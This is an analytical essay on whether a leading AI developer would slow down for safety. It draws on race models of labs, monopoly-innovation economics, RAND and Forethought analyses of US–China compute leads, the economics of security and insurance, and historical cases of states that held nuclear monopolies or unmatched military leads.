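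Competition adds more danger when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race forever, which makes a disaster certain. Distrust can have the same result, because a firm that thinks its rival will never stop has little reason to stop first. But faster detection can also make both firms hesitate to stop, because each loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

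### How much danger a month of delay must remove

Gan models a race between three labs, from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research. At full speed, with half of the compute going to this research, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe.

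A lab accepts another month of delay only if

V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here V is the total hazard, over the whole period, that a month of delay avoids when all labs slow down together. N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. κ (kappa) measures how much arriving early helps a lab win the commercial prize. At Gan's value of 0.075, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, set at one half.

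The condition comes from comparing what a single lab gains and loses by delaying a month. Each lab accounts for 1/N of the danger, so its own delay removes only V/N. The lab loses r because its payoff arrives a month later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because its chance of winning falls. Multiplying everything by N gives the formula.

With three labs, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Reducing the hazard by that much would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Each lab rejects a month of delay that would reduce the hazard by less than that.

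Under a rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the hurdle is only 0.25%, because no lab loses ground by waiting and the rule accounts for all of the saved hazard. A lab without rivals has the same hurdle, because N = 1 removes the contest term and leaves only r. It would cut research to 0.06% of its compute and take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

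Gan's labs start level, so the paper gives no hurdle for a leader with rivals behind it. But the condition it rests on also works for a lab with a better chance of winning. If p is that chance, Gan's assumptions about the prize give a hurdle of

N[r + 3κp(1 − p)/(1 + 3p)]

The table applies this to a leader with two evenly matched rivals. "Lead" here means the lead that remains when the leader finishes, after any slowing down.

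| Remaining lead | Chance of winning the prize | Hazard a month of delay must save |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 8.3% |
| 12 months | 55% | 7.0% |
| 24 months | 75% | 4.6% |
| 48 months | 95% | 1.6% |
| No rivals at all | 100% | 0.25% |

A one-year lead barely lowers the hurdle, because the leader could still easily lose. A two-year lead lowers it to slightly less than the 5.0% that Gan finds for two evenly matched labs, which spend 11% of their compute on research and finish in about 28 months. A leader with a similar hurdle would also spend about a tenth of its compute on research, but it would finish almost ten months later than at full speed. It would therefore have to start nearly three years ahead to end up two years ahead of rivals that kept racing.

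A group of labs that followed a common rule could make better use of a one-year lead. If the rule can delay the end of the period by up to 12 months, the best research share is 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47%.

The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which presents its proposals as tentative. The 8.3% hurdle follows from Gan's assumption that racing labs spend half of their compute on research, not from measurements of how AI companies behave. If full speed brings a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the same assumption gives a hurdle of only 1.7%.

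A lab without rivals is also unusually patient in the model. It receives its entire payoff at the end of the period and earns nothing from better AI systems before then, so its only reason to hurry is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, profits rise with every improvement, and even a firm whose rival is stuck may race. Whether a developer far ahead of everyone would slow down therefore depends heavily on how much it would earn from better AI systems if nobody were trying to catch up.

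### More safety work, or one careful lab

In Gan's model, labs race faster if they must spend more than the usual 5% of their compute on safety. If the requirement is 10%, they raise research from 50% of their compute to 59%. If it is 25%, they spend the remaining 75% on research and leave none for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%, but it would be only 4% if the same safety spending came with a common rule on research.

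The labs speed up because extra safety work leaves less danger for a month of delay to remove, while the reduction in danger needed to justify that delay stays the same. Similarly, if safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed. But the labs would respond by racing faster, so it would fall only to 66%. The model probably exaggerates this response, since its labs lose no revenue when they take compute away from customers.

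One careful lab among three also reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts research to 0.06% of its compute, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is only 27% as large as it would be if the same limit applied to all three labs.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about the rivals, finding that competitors should slow down if one company convincingly commits to more caution, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each of the N labs keeps whether it wins or not, and they speed up if the prize is smaller. With two labs, that threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With four labs, the prize would have to be more than eight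 times what each lab keeps. Gan's three labs are exactly at the threshold, so a small slowdown by one has no effect on the others.

The race also slows if getting ahead becomes impossible. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would advance together, and Gan finds that they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave some findings out, and their publications reach foreign competitors, so publishing would remove only part of the incentive to race.

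### Taking safety compute from customers or from research

A leader that wants to spend more compute on safety has to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan's companion paper on compute allocation compares the two for a single lab under a regulator. The regulator wants to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, but it limits how much service customers lose. It also delays no capability by more than 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the lab. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers.

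At the allocation where Gan compares the two sources, a unit of safety compute removes 25% more hazard if it comes from research than if it comes from customers, because slowing research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the end of the period, when the lab can serve them with the compute it no longer needs for capability research.

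The extra safety compute should therefore come from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of the lab's total compute after the period ends, and from capability research if they could use less. But if research takes more than 64% of compute to begin with, slowing it loses so little time that the safety compute should come from research however much customers could use. According to Anthropic's accounts, paying customers made up no more than 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining share, at least 73%, included free users and internal work as well as research.

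The timing of extra safety compute matters more than its source. Suppose it all comes from customers, who lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the period. Devoting a constant 14.8% of compute to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. For the same loss of service, a plan that starts with more than a third of compute in safety and returns to 5% halfway through the capability range lowers it to 51%. The early plan works better because knowledge gained early reduces the danger of every later model, and because customers lose less while models are weaker and the lab has fewer chips.

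This plan uses none of the lab's lead, because capability research continues at full speed. Letting the lab slow research as well would improve the result by less than one percentage point. Even when the regulator lets customers lose six times as much service, the best plans for the main cases delay each capability by at most 5.5 months, so a lab with a year's lead could carry out any of them without being overtaken. In this model, the loss to customers limits the lab's safety compute, and a longer lead would not change that.

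In both of Gan's papers, a lab's total compute grows at the same rate whatever the lab decides. A lab that slows down uses that compute differently.

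## Models of keeping a lead: compute, theft and outside protection

Whether a leader would also buy less compute depends on how much it could still gain from better models and how much it would lose if a rival built them first. Economists' models of monopolists, developed long before AI, suggest that a leader spends less on research once its lead is secure, though it may still want to keep its chips. A secure lead gives a leader less reason to cut security spending, because a valuable model remains worth stealing however far ahead its owner is.

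### What a better model is worth to the leader

Baker (2007) describes a familiar dispute in economics over whether monopoly or competition favours innovation. Joseph Schumpeter is associated with the case for monopoly, and Kenneth Arrow with the case for competition. Arrow's 1962 argument rests on what economists now call the replacement effect, in which a monopolist that launches a better product loses the profits from its old one.

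Suppose a leader earns $20bn a year from its current model and would earn $30bn from a better one. If nobody else can build the better model, the leader gains only $10bn a year by building it. An outsider with the better model would have to compete with the leader's old one and might earn $16bn a year, but all of that would be new income. The outsider therefore has more reason to pay for the research.

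Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that the leader also has to consider what happens if it does nothing. If the outsider's model would cut the leader's profits to $6bn, the leader should compare $30bn with $6bn, not with $20bn. Developing the new model first is then worth $24bn a year to the leader and still $16bn to the outsider. The leader has the stronger incentive whenever one firm alone would earn more than two competing firms together, as in this example ($30bn against $22bn).

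The size of the lead determines which argument matters more. If q is the chance that a rival will build the better model when the leader does not, the leader's expected gain from building it is 10 + 14q, in billions of dollars a year. In a close race, q is near 1 and the gain is about $24bn. With a decisive capability, q is 0 and the gain is $10bn. The leader has a stronger incentive than the outsider only if q is above 43%.

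Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objects that the pre-emption result depends on patents being impossible to sell. If firms can trade them, an entrant that is better at research always wins the patent race. An AI leader could similarly buy or license a rival's model, if competition law allowed it. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that pre-emption can also fail when the new product would wipe out the old one and the timing of success is uncertain, because the leader's spending on research then also brings forward the end of its current profits.

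A better AI model does not shut rivals out the way a patent does, because they can still train their own. Buying scarce chips may come closer, since rivals cannot use the chips the leader has bought. A leader that still fears being overtaken might therefore buy more compute than its research and customers would justify.

### Easing off once the follower gives up

In Christopher Harris and John Vickers's 1985 model of a race, firms take turns and pay more to move faster. A follower that is far enough behind gives up, and the leader then continues at a leisurely pace.

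An invented example shows why. Two firms are racing for a $100bn prize. In one turn, a firm can take one step for $10bn, two for $30bn, three for $60bn or four for $100bn. The leader is two steps from the finish and the follower is four. If the follower takes three steps, the leader takes its last two at once and wins, and the follower has wasted $60bn. If the follower takes all four, it wins but spends as much as the prize is worth. The follower therefore stays where it is, and the leader takes its two steps one at a time, for $20bn instead of $30bn.

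The leader can reduce its effort only because it could quickly increase it again if it had to. An AI developer in that position would keep its chips but use a smaller share of them for research, so its compute spending would stay high. In practice, the follower is also less certain to give up. When Harris and Vickers added luck to a model of the race in 1987, they found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work hardest when they are close.

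### When an early lead compounds

These models treat the prize as fixed, but a lead in AI might generate income and data that widen the lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, models this possibility with two economies that use AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware.

Once the initial head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful, the quality gap x and the deployment gap z change as follows:

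change in x = λₓ·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x + λ_z·z

The two λ (lambda) terms are usually negative and measure how fast each gap closes by itself, as the follower copies and catches up. β is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ is how much having better AI increases the leader's use of it. If both λ terms are negative, the lead compounds when βρ is larger than λₓλ_z. In one of RAND's illustrative cases, both gaps would close at 20% a year by themselves, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The lead grows because βρ is 0.81 and λₓλ_z is only 0.04. In another case, with λ terms of −0.25, β at 0.05 and ρ at 0.1, the lead disappears.

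If chips limit how widely AI can be used, a lead can also grow through another loop, in which a richer economy buys more hardware, uses more AI and learns more from it. The strength of this loop depends on μ (mu), the rate at which an advantage in income turns into an advantage in hardware. RAND's range for μ corresponds to extra spending on AI infrastructure of between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year. If all the gaps would close at 20% a year by themselves and β is 0.9, then by RAND's condition the lead compounds only if μ is above about 0.036, which corresponds to extra spending of roughly 3.6% of GDP a year. Under these assumptions, a leader that stopped putting its extra income into chips would slowly lose its lead.

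RAND ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The economies converged in about a fifth of them. The income gap reached a hundredfold within 20 years in 39% to 62% of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusts. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the economies converged.

These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the range of values RAND chose to sample. The parameter λₓ is positive when better AI directly speeds up further AI progress, as it did in 96% of the simulations that reached the hundredfold gap. But RAND drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which already makes it positive in five eighths of all draws. The model also leaves out misuse and loss of control, so it cannot show whether a leader should slow down for safety.

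A very large lead could be cheap to maintain. If a follower invested 10% of its income in hardware, a leader with a hundred times the follower's income could match that investment with 0.1% of its own. At a fivefold gap, the leader is less secure. RAND finds that if the lead rests on accumulated hardware and experience, a follower that tries at this point to restrict the leader's chips and slow its research can prevent a hundredfold gap in over 90% of cases. If AI progress feeds on itself, this works in only 12%. A leader that relies on hardware for its lead therefore has more reason to keep investing.

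### Can the US afford to slow down?

The United States has a large compute lead over China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of total compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of more than six to one. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the ratio is now about nine to one. It argues that this lead is large enough for the US to run its frontier research below full speed while it continues to deploy AI.

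The argument relies more on the US lead in compute, which Parrack considers worth several years, than on the lead in research, which is only a few months. A leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, but its research is only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because research is hard to divide among more chips. So a US lab could give up part of its research lead to improve safety and security, then either match Chinese research with a fraction of its own compute, or use twice as much compute as China and pull ahead again.

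Meanwhile, most US chips could run AI workers for companies and the military. Suppose the US has nine units of compute and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research. The US then has 8.5 units left for deployment, 17 times as much as China. Parrack gives this ratio, but it allows for only one US research effort. If three US labs each used half a unit, the ratio would be 15.

Pacing might also slow a developer less than it appears to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that a steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks.

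Parrack considers the objections that China might pool its compute when the US cannot, that export controls might fail, and that the US might lose its lead by accident. The first is serious because the comparison between labs matters more for research than the national totals. At a ratio of 3.5 to one between the leading US and Chinese labs, the Chinese lab would overtake the US one if it received all of China's compute and now has less than about 29% of it. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that concentrated compute is what counts, and that China has enough chips to match US training runs of around 100,000 processors. But it also forecasts that a single frontier model will need millions of them by 2030, which would make pooling less effective. Export controls matter here too, because China would have more chips to pool if they failed.

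How easily the US could lose its lead by accident depends on how much each cut in compute would reduce its capabilities. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top US labs have about 16 times the compute of Chinese labs, which should give them a 13-month lead. If each doubling of compute adds equally to that lead, a US lab that gave up half its compute would lose only a little over three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the same cut would shorten the lead by about four to seven months.

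China's actual lag, measured by model release dates, is about seven months. It is probably shorter than the 13 months because Chinese labs learn from US models, often by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). If US labs held back their releases, Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the US lead, while limits on compute or on automated research would use up part of it but probably not all.

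Policymakers, however, may never consider their lead large enough to slow down, even when the compute figures would allow it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the US would need to be before it slowed down, and nobody had a clear answer.

Parrack's argument also depends on the US keeping its chips. It supports a smaller research share and more spending on safety and security, but not less spending on compute. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, similarly thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the US defends its compute advantage.

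### Protecting a lead from theft

A lead in research is worth little if a rival can copy it. The standard model of how much to spend on preventing this comes from Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm that would lose L from a breach faces a breach probability of v if it spends nothing. In one version of the model, spending z lowers the probability to v/(az + 1), where a measures how well the spending works. The firm minimises its expected loss plus its spending:

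vL/(az + 1) + z

As in the budget model, the saving from one more dollar, here avL/(az + 1)², should equal that dollar, so

z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

The table uses invented numbers. In the base case, a stolen model would cost its owner $1,000m, the chance of theft without protection is 40%, and a is 0.1 per million dollars.

| Case | Best security spending | Chance of theft that remains |
|---|---|---|
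| Base case | $53m | 6.3% |
| The model is worth four times as much | $116m | 3.2% |
| It is worth four times as much and theft is twice as likely without protection | $169m | 4.5% |
| An outside guard halves the chance of theft without protection | $35m | 4.5% |

A lead raises both L and v, so it increases spending under this formula. Because of the square root, a model worth four times as much justifies a little over twice the spending. The formula treats the thief's effort as fixed, so these figures may be too low. The best defence generally costs more when thieves can choose how hard to try.

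Even a decisive capability would not remove this incentive. Its holder could safely do less research only while rivals could not steal the capability. Theft would also shorten the lead that lets the developer do safety work, making that work harder to sustain. L excludes any harm to the public from attacks using a stolen model, unless the owner has to pay for it.

The outside guard lowers the owner's best level of spending from $53m to $35m. If the owner had kept spending $53m, the chance of theft would have fallen to 3.2%, so the spending cut undoes about 41% of the guard's benefit. In the budget model at the start, the developer's cut undid the entire benefit. How much safety a government adds by guarding a developer therefore depends on how quickly the returns to the developer's own spending fall.

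Competitors do some of their copying through the product itself, by training their own models on its outputs (distillation). ChinaTalk cites the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation closes about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead that US compute should provide. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are collecting outputs for training. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these safeguards have reduced such data collection by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Developers also can't hide everything, because paying customers need to see the finished code and many of the model's actions.

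### What a developer cannot defend alone

Governments are the most capable thieves of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, level 3 against criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Parrack cites this work for the conclusion that frontier labs are not on track to withstand a state attacker and would probably need help.

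Outside help could increase a developer's own spending under Gordon and Loeb's second formula for the breach probability, v raised to the power az + 1. In this formula, security spending does very little if a breach is almost certain to begin with. If a is still 0.1, L is still $1,000m and a state attacker has a 99% chance of success against an undefended developer, the first dollar of security reduces the expected loss by slightly less than a dollar, so the developer should spend nothing. If a government's counterintelligence and secure buildings cut that chance to 80%, the developer should spend $129m of its own, which lowers the risk of theft to 4.5%.

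A guard therefore replaces the developer's own effort when the developer could have defended itself reasonably well, but can encourage that effort when the developer would otherwise have no hope of defending itself. Slowing down might also help. Parrack argues that it would give US labs time to improve their security, including in ways they could not buy quickly.

### Insurance, liability caps and rescue

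A government can also protect a developer by paying for losses instead of preventing them. Ehrlich and Becker's 1972 analysis of insurance distinguishes a customer's efforts to make an accident less likely (self-protection) from its efforts to reduce the damage (self-insurance). They found that people who buy insurance do less to limit damage, since the insurer now pays for it. The effect on prevention again depends on whether the insurer can observe those efforts, and insurance sometimes encourages them.

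Suppose a company owns $100m and has a 50% chance of an accident that would cost it $90m. For $8m it can cut the chance to 40%, which saves $9m on average. An insurer covers the entire loss and charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The table shows what the company has left in each case, in millions of dollars.

| Case | Without prevention | With prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, no accident | 100 | 92 |
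| Uninsured, accident | 10 | 2 |
| Insured, same premium either way | 55 | 47 |
| Insured, premium reflects prevention | 55 | 56 |

Prevention is worth its price on average, but a cautious uninsured company may still refuse to buy it, because paying would leave the company with only $2m if the accident happened anyway. One that values money logarithmically, so that losing half its wealth is equally bad however much it has, refuses. An insured company pays for prevention only if the insurer notices and lowers the premium.

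A cap on liability works like free insurance for losses above the cap. If the whole $500bn loss in the budget model's base case consists of victims' claims, a $50bn cap leaves the developer with a tenth of the loss. This cuts its best safety spending from $7.8bn to $3.2bn, as in the earlier table. The cap has no effect if the developer owns less than $50bn, because it could not have paid more anyway.

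A promise of rescue has the same weakness if it is free and unconditional, and research on insured banks tests whether such promises make firms take more risk. But a government can attach conditions. Without any promise, the base-case developer's safety spending and remaining expected loss add up to $9.8bn. If a government offered to cover 80% of the loss only if the developer spent a required amount on safety, the developer would accept a requirement of up to about $9.7bn. It would spend $7.8bn on safety without protection, and only $4.6bn if the same promise were unconditional.

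This works only if the government can check the spending and would let a careless developer fail. A government that relied on the developer's models for its own defence might have to rescue the developer even if it had been careless.

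## Historical record: states that gained a decisive weapon or an unmatched lead

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model of an arms race predicts what a state does when its rival weakens. If x is the state's level of arms and y is its rival's, x changes at the rate

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

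The state arms faster when its rival has more arms (the term ky) and slows down as its own arms become a burden (ax). The constant g covers every other reason to arm, which Richardson called grievance. A matching equation describes the rival. The state's arms stop changing when dx/dt is zero, which gives

x = (ky + g)/a

Suppose k is 0.5, a is 1 and g is 10. Against a rival with 60 units of arms, the state settles at 40. If the rival's arms fall to 0, the state cuts its own only to 10, because g still gives it a reason to spend. The cut is gradual, and after one unit of time the state still has 21.

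A decisive weapon works differently, because the rival keeps its arms. The weapon may instead lower k, the strength of the state's response to those arms. Halving k from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the state's arms from 40 to 25. This is called nuclear substitution when the weapon is the atomic bomb and the savings come from conventional forces. But a new weapon may also make a state more ambitious, which raises g. If g rises from 10 to 25 at the same time, the state's arms return to 40.

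Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two alliances that fought the First World War, which grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that domestic pressures alone could have produced the same growth, and that later research found only limited evidence for stable equations of this type. Statistical work on the American and Soviet nuclear stockpiles up to the mid-1980s found no arms race of this kind, because the US arsenal did not respond to changes in the Soviet one. The equation is therefore more useful for distinguishing between explanations of military spending than for predicting budgets.

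### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and in those four years it dismantled most of its armed forces. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Formative Years, 1947-1950*, an official history, the United States had over 12 million troops when World War II ended and fewer than 1.6 million in June 1947. The Army shrank from 91 divisions to 10, all below full strength, and the Navy from 1,166 combat ships to 343.

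US defence spending fell from $83.0bn in 1945 to $9.1bn in 1948, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2002* (2002). The table uses its figures, adjusted for inflation, for this and three later turning points. The troop numbers in the first row come from the official history. All years for US spending are fiscal years, which then ended in June.

| Years | Period | Defence spending (billions of 2002 dollars) | Active-duty troops |
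|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 to 1948 | Nuclear monopoly | 1,124 to 108 | Over 12m to under 1.6m (by 1947) |
| 1950 to 1953 | Korean War | 155 to 462 | 1.46m to 3.56m |
| 1953 to 1960 | Eisenhower's New Look | 462 to 345 | 3.56m to 2.48m |
| 1989 to 1998 | End of the Cold War | 428 to 297 | 2.13m to 1.41m |

The bomb probably explains little of the fall in military spending after 1945. The official history attributes the fall mainly to domestic causes. The public wanted the troops home, and President Truman wanted to balance the budget. He capped military spending at a third of the government's expected revenue and gave the military what remained after funding other departments. Nuclear weapons had a limited role in military planning. There were few of them, and each weighed about 10,000 pounds and needed a specially modified aircraft.

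After the First World War, when no country had a decisive weapon, US defence spending fell by 93% between 1919 and 1922, compared with 89% between 1945 and 1948 (neither figure is adjusted for inflation). By 1923 it was back to 0.8% of national income, the same share as in 1910. In 1948 it was still 3.6%, three times the share in 1939. The United States therefore disarmed less completely after 1945, when it had a nuclear monopoly, than after the First World War. It had taken on new commitments in Europe and Asia, and its officials did not want to be as unprepared as they had been at Pearl Harbor.

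The cuts also ended before the monopoly did. Spending rose by 38% after inflation in the year to June 1949, which ended two months before the first Soviet nuclear test. The bomb had not stopped the Soviet Union from challenging the United States in other ways. Organski and Fox give the example of the 1948 blockade of Berlin, which Soviet leaders began when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

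The monopoly may have had more influence on what the military bought. Discover's *How the Atomic Bomb Myth Disarmed America* argues that much of the money went to bombers that could deliver the bomb, while the Army had to neglect its infantry weapons, tanks and artillery.

The American nuclear monopoly was not a decisive capability. Planners had so few bombs that they hesitated to predict whether using them would settle a war, and the Soviet Union caught up within four years against American wishes. The period shows how a state behaved with a large but temporary lead, not what a state would do if nobody could ever catch up.

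### Rearmament after 1949

In early 1950, US officials drafted NSC-68, a policy paper that proposed the largest peacetime rearmament in US history. Truman had already lowered the ceiling for the next defence budget, and the government had not approved or implemented the paper when the Korean War began in June, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (2000). Over the next three years, defence spending tripled, adjusted for inflation, and the number of troops more than doubled.

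The loss of the monopoly and the outbreak of war came within ten months of each other, so the budget figures do not show their separate effects. But the war alone does not explain why, in 1960, seven years after the armistice, the United States was still spending more than twice as much as in 1950 and had a million more troops. This fits Harris and Vickers's race model, in which both sides work hardest when the race is close, although by then the United States had also promised to defend many more countries.

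### Eisenhower's New Look

President Eisenhower's New Look policy of 1953 was the most deliberate American attempt to substitute nuclear weapons for conventional forces. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1953-1954* (Watson, 1998) describes it as both a modernisation of strategy and a way to save money. Eisenhower wanted to cut defence spending by almost a third and have allies provide more of the ground troops, according to The National Interest's *How Eisenhower Reshaped the Joint Chiefs and U.S. Military Strategy*. The Army shrank from 1.5 million soldiers to 1 million by 1955, while the Air Force received 40% of the military budget, according to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs.

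Spending fell by about a quarter between 1953 and 1960, after adjusting for inflation. But most of the drop came in the first two years, when the end of the Korean War would have reduced spending anyway. The years from 1955 to 1960 are a better test of the policy. Troop numbers fell by another 16% in those years, but spending fell by only 9%.

New weapons absorbed part of the savings, so the bomb replaced soldiers more than it reduced the budget. In 1957 the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, ordered a cut of 100,000 troops to save almost $200m. Time's *National Affairs The Squeeze* attributed this round of cuts mostly to the rising costs of missile research, electronics, materials and labour.

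The cut in troops lasted until 1961. The next year, their number rose from 2.48 million to 2.81 million. The political scientist Ahsan Butt explains in *Guns and Butter in Pakistan* (Foreign Policy, 2015) why the United States gave up the strategy behind the New Look. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons, Moscow no longer believed that NATO would start a nuclear war over every Soviet move. For smaller conflicts, NATO needed conventional forces, which cost far more.

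### Britain's 1957 defence review

Butt writes that Britain's 1952 Global Strategy Paper made the most persuasive case for relying on nuclear weapons, mainly because of the country's dire economic situation. In 1957 the defence minister, Duncan Sandys, acted on this reasoning and announced a review under which Britain would keep its nuclear deterrent, end conscription and cut its armed forces from about 690,000 people to about 375,000 by the end of 1962.

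This cut lasted much longer than Eisenhower's, since Britain never brought conscription back. It is the strongest example here of a lasting reduction in troops after a state acquired the bomb. But the bomb was only one cause. The Suez crisis a few months earlier had exposed Britain's financial weakness, and the country needed fewer soldiers as it gave up its empire. It could also count on American protection through NATO.

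### Pakistan after 1998

Pakistan seemed to have good reason to spend less on conventional arms after its nuclear tests of May 1998. It was poor, and the tests had made an invasion by India, its much larger neighbour, very unlikely. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who ran Pakistan's nuclear arsenal for 15 years, argued in 2015 that nuclear weapons had made conventional war in South Asia "near redundant", so both countries could spend more on their people.

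Pakistan did not make this saving. In the year after the tests, India raised its conventional defence spending by 28% and Pakistan raised its defence spending by 10%, according to the Pakistani newspaper Daily Times. *Analysing the economic impact of military expenditure in Pakistan* (Khalid, 2015) reports that defence still took 18% of Pakistan's national budget in 2015. After Pakistan and India fought again in May 2025, Pakistan's defence spending jumped and it set up a new Army Rocket Force Command. *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (Tasleem, 2026) interprets this as a shift of emphasis from nuclear to conventional strength.

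Butt gives three reasons why Pakistan kept spending. First, nuclear weapons are nearly useless against insurgents such as the Taliban, whom Pakistan has fought since 2004. Israel has the same problem with guerrilla and terrorist groups, and it continues to buy advanced conventional weapons although no other country in its region has the bomb. Second, Pakistan needs conventional forces to make its nuclear threats believable, because without them its only choices in a small conflict would be to give way or start a nuclear war. Third, its army wants to change the border in Kashmir, which takes soldiers and tanks. The dispute also helps the army keep its political power.

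In Richardson's equation, the need for credible threats limits how far k can fall, while the insurgency and the claim to Kashmir raise g. Smith describes work by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator suggesting that a lead can even create some of these other threats. A state that dominates one military technology gives its opponents a reason to turn to another, such as terrorist attacks.

### When does substitution work?

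Butt (2015), in *Do Nuclear Weapons Affect the Guns-butter Trade-off?*, generalizes from the Pakistani case, arguing that a state can replace conventional forces with nuclear ones only if it is content with its borders and nuclear deterrence alone can meet the threats it faces. Butt also looks at Britain, China, France, India, Israel, the Soviet Union and the United States, and concludes that states rarely meet these conditions, and never for long. None of the established nuclear powers had a sustained slowdown in conventional spending after getting the bomb.

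The American and British cases fit this conclusion only partly. Eisenhower kept total defence spending roughly level in the second half of the 1950s while troop numbers kept falling, and Britain's troop cuts were permanent. Whether these count as sustained substitution depends on whether one measures money or soldiers, and on how long the change must last.

A harder problem is that nobody knows what these states would have spent without the bomb. Suppose that in the example above, a nuclear weapon halves k to 0.25 while the rival doubles its arms from 60 to 120. Without the weapon, the state's own arms would have risen from 40 to 70. Because they stay at 40 instead, the weapon seems to have saved nothing. Smith reports some evidence of a weaker response in South Asia. From 1962 to 1997, Indian and Pakistani military spending followed a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction, which broke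 down at about the time both countries went nuclear. A fall in k could explain this, but so could other changes in those years.

Pakistan's case is also closer to protection than to a lead. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in the same month, so Pakistan gained a defence against a stronger neighbour without getting ahead of it.

### The United States after the Soviet collapse

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 is the closest real case to Richardson's example of a rival whose arms disappear. US defence spending fell by 31% after inflation between 1989 and 1998, and the number of active troops fell by a third. The Army went from 18 active divisions to 10 and the Navy from 567 ships to 333.

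The state in Richardson's example cuts its arms by 75%, while the United States cut its spending by 31%. If the loss of its rival was the only thing that changed for the United States, less than a third of its spending had been a response to the Soviet Union. But Russia kept a large nuclear arsenal, and the United States found new uses for its forces in the Persian Gulf and the Balkans. In 1998 it spent almost exactly as much, after inflation, as in 1979, when it still had a superpower rival.

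Some of the cuts would probably have happened anyway. The amount Congress allowed the government to commit to defence peaked in 1985 and had fallen by 10% by September 1989, shortly before the Berlin Wall opened. Interest on the national debt then took up almost 15% of federal spending, up from 9% in 1980, which left less for everything else.

The cuts were also uneven. The next table shows how the main parts of the defence budget changed between 1985 and 2001, after inflation.

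| Part of the budget | Change |
|---|---|
| Buying weapons and equipment | −56% |
| Military personnel | −32% |
| Research, development and testing | −10% |
| Operations and maintenance | −8% |
| Department of Energy defence work, mainly nuclear | +28% |

The United States protected the research that kept it ahead but bought far fewer weapons, which it could do because it still had the equipment from the build-up of the early 1980s. Defence funding fell for 13 years. It started to rise again in 1999, before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and although no new rival as strong as the Soviet Union had emerged.

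### Where the comparison with AI fails

After 1991, the United States cut its military hardware but maintained its research. A leading AI developer might do the opposite, as the models of keeping a lead suggested, because it can still use its spare chips, whereas a state earns nothing from tanks it no longer needs.

Security spending is closer to military spending, because both respond to attackers. The United States cut its military spending in the 1990s after the Soviet collapse removed the main attacker it was preparing for. A developer's lead over rivals does not remove the thieves it has to guard against, so those cuts give no reason to expect a leading developer to spend less on security.

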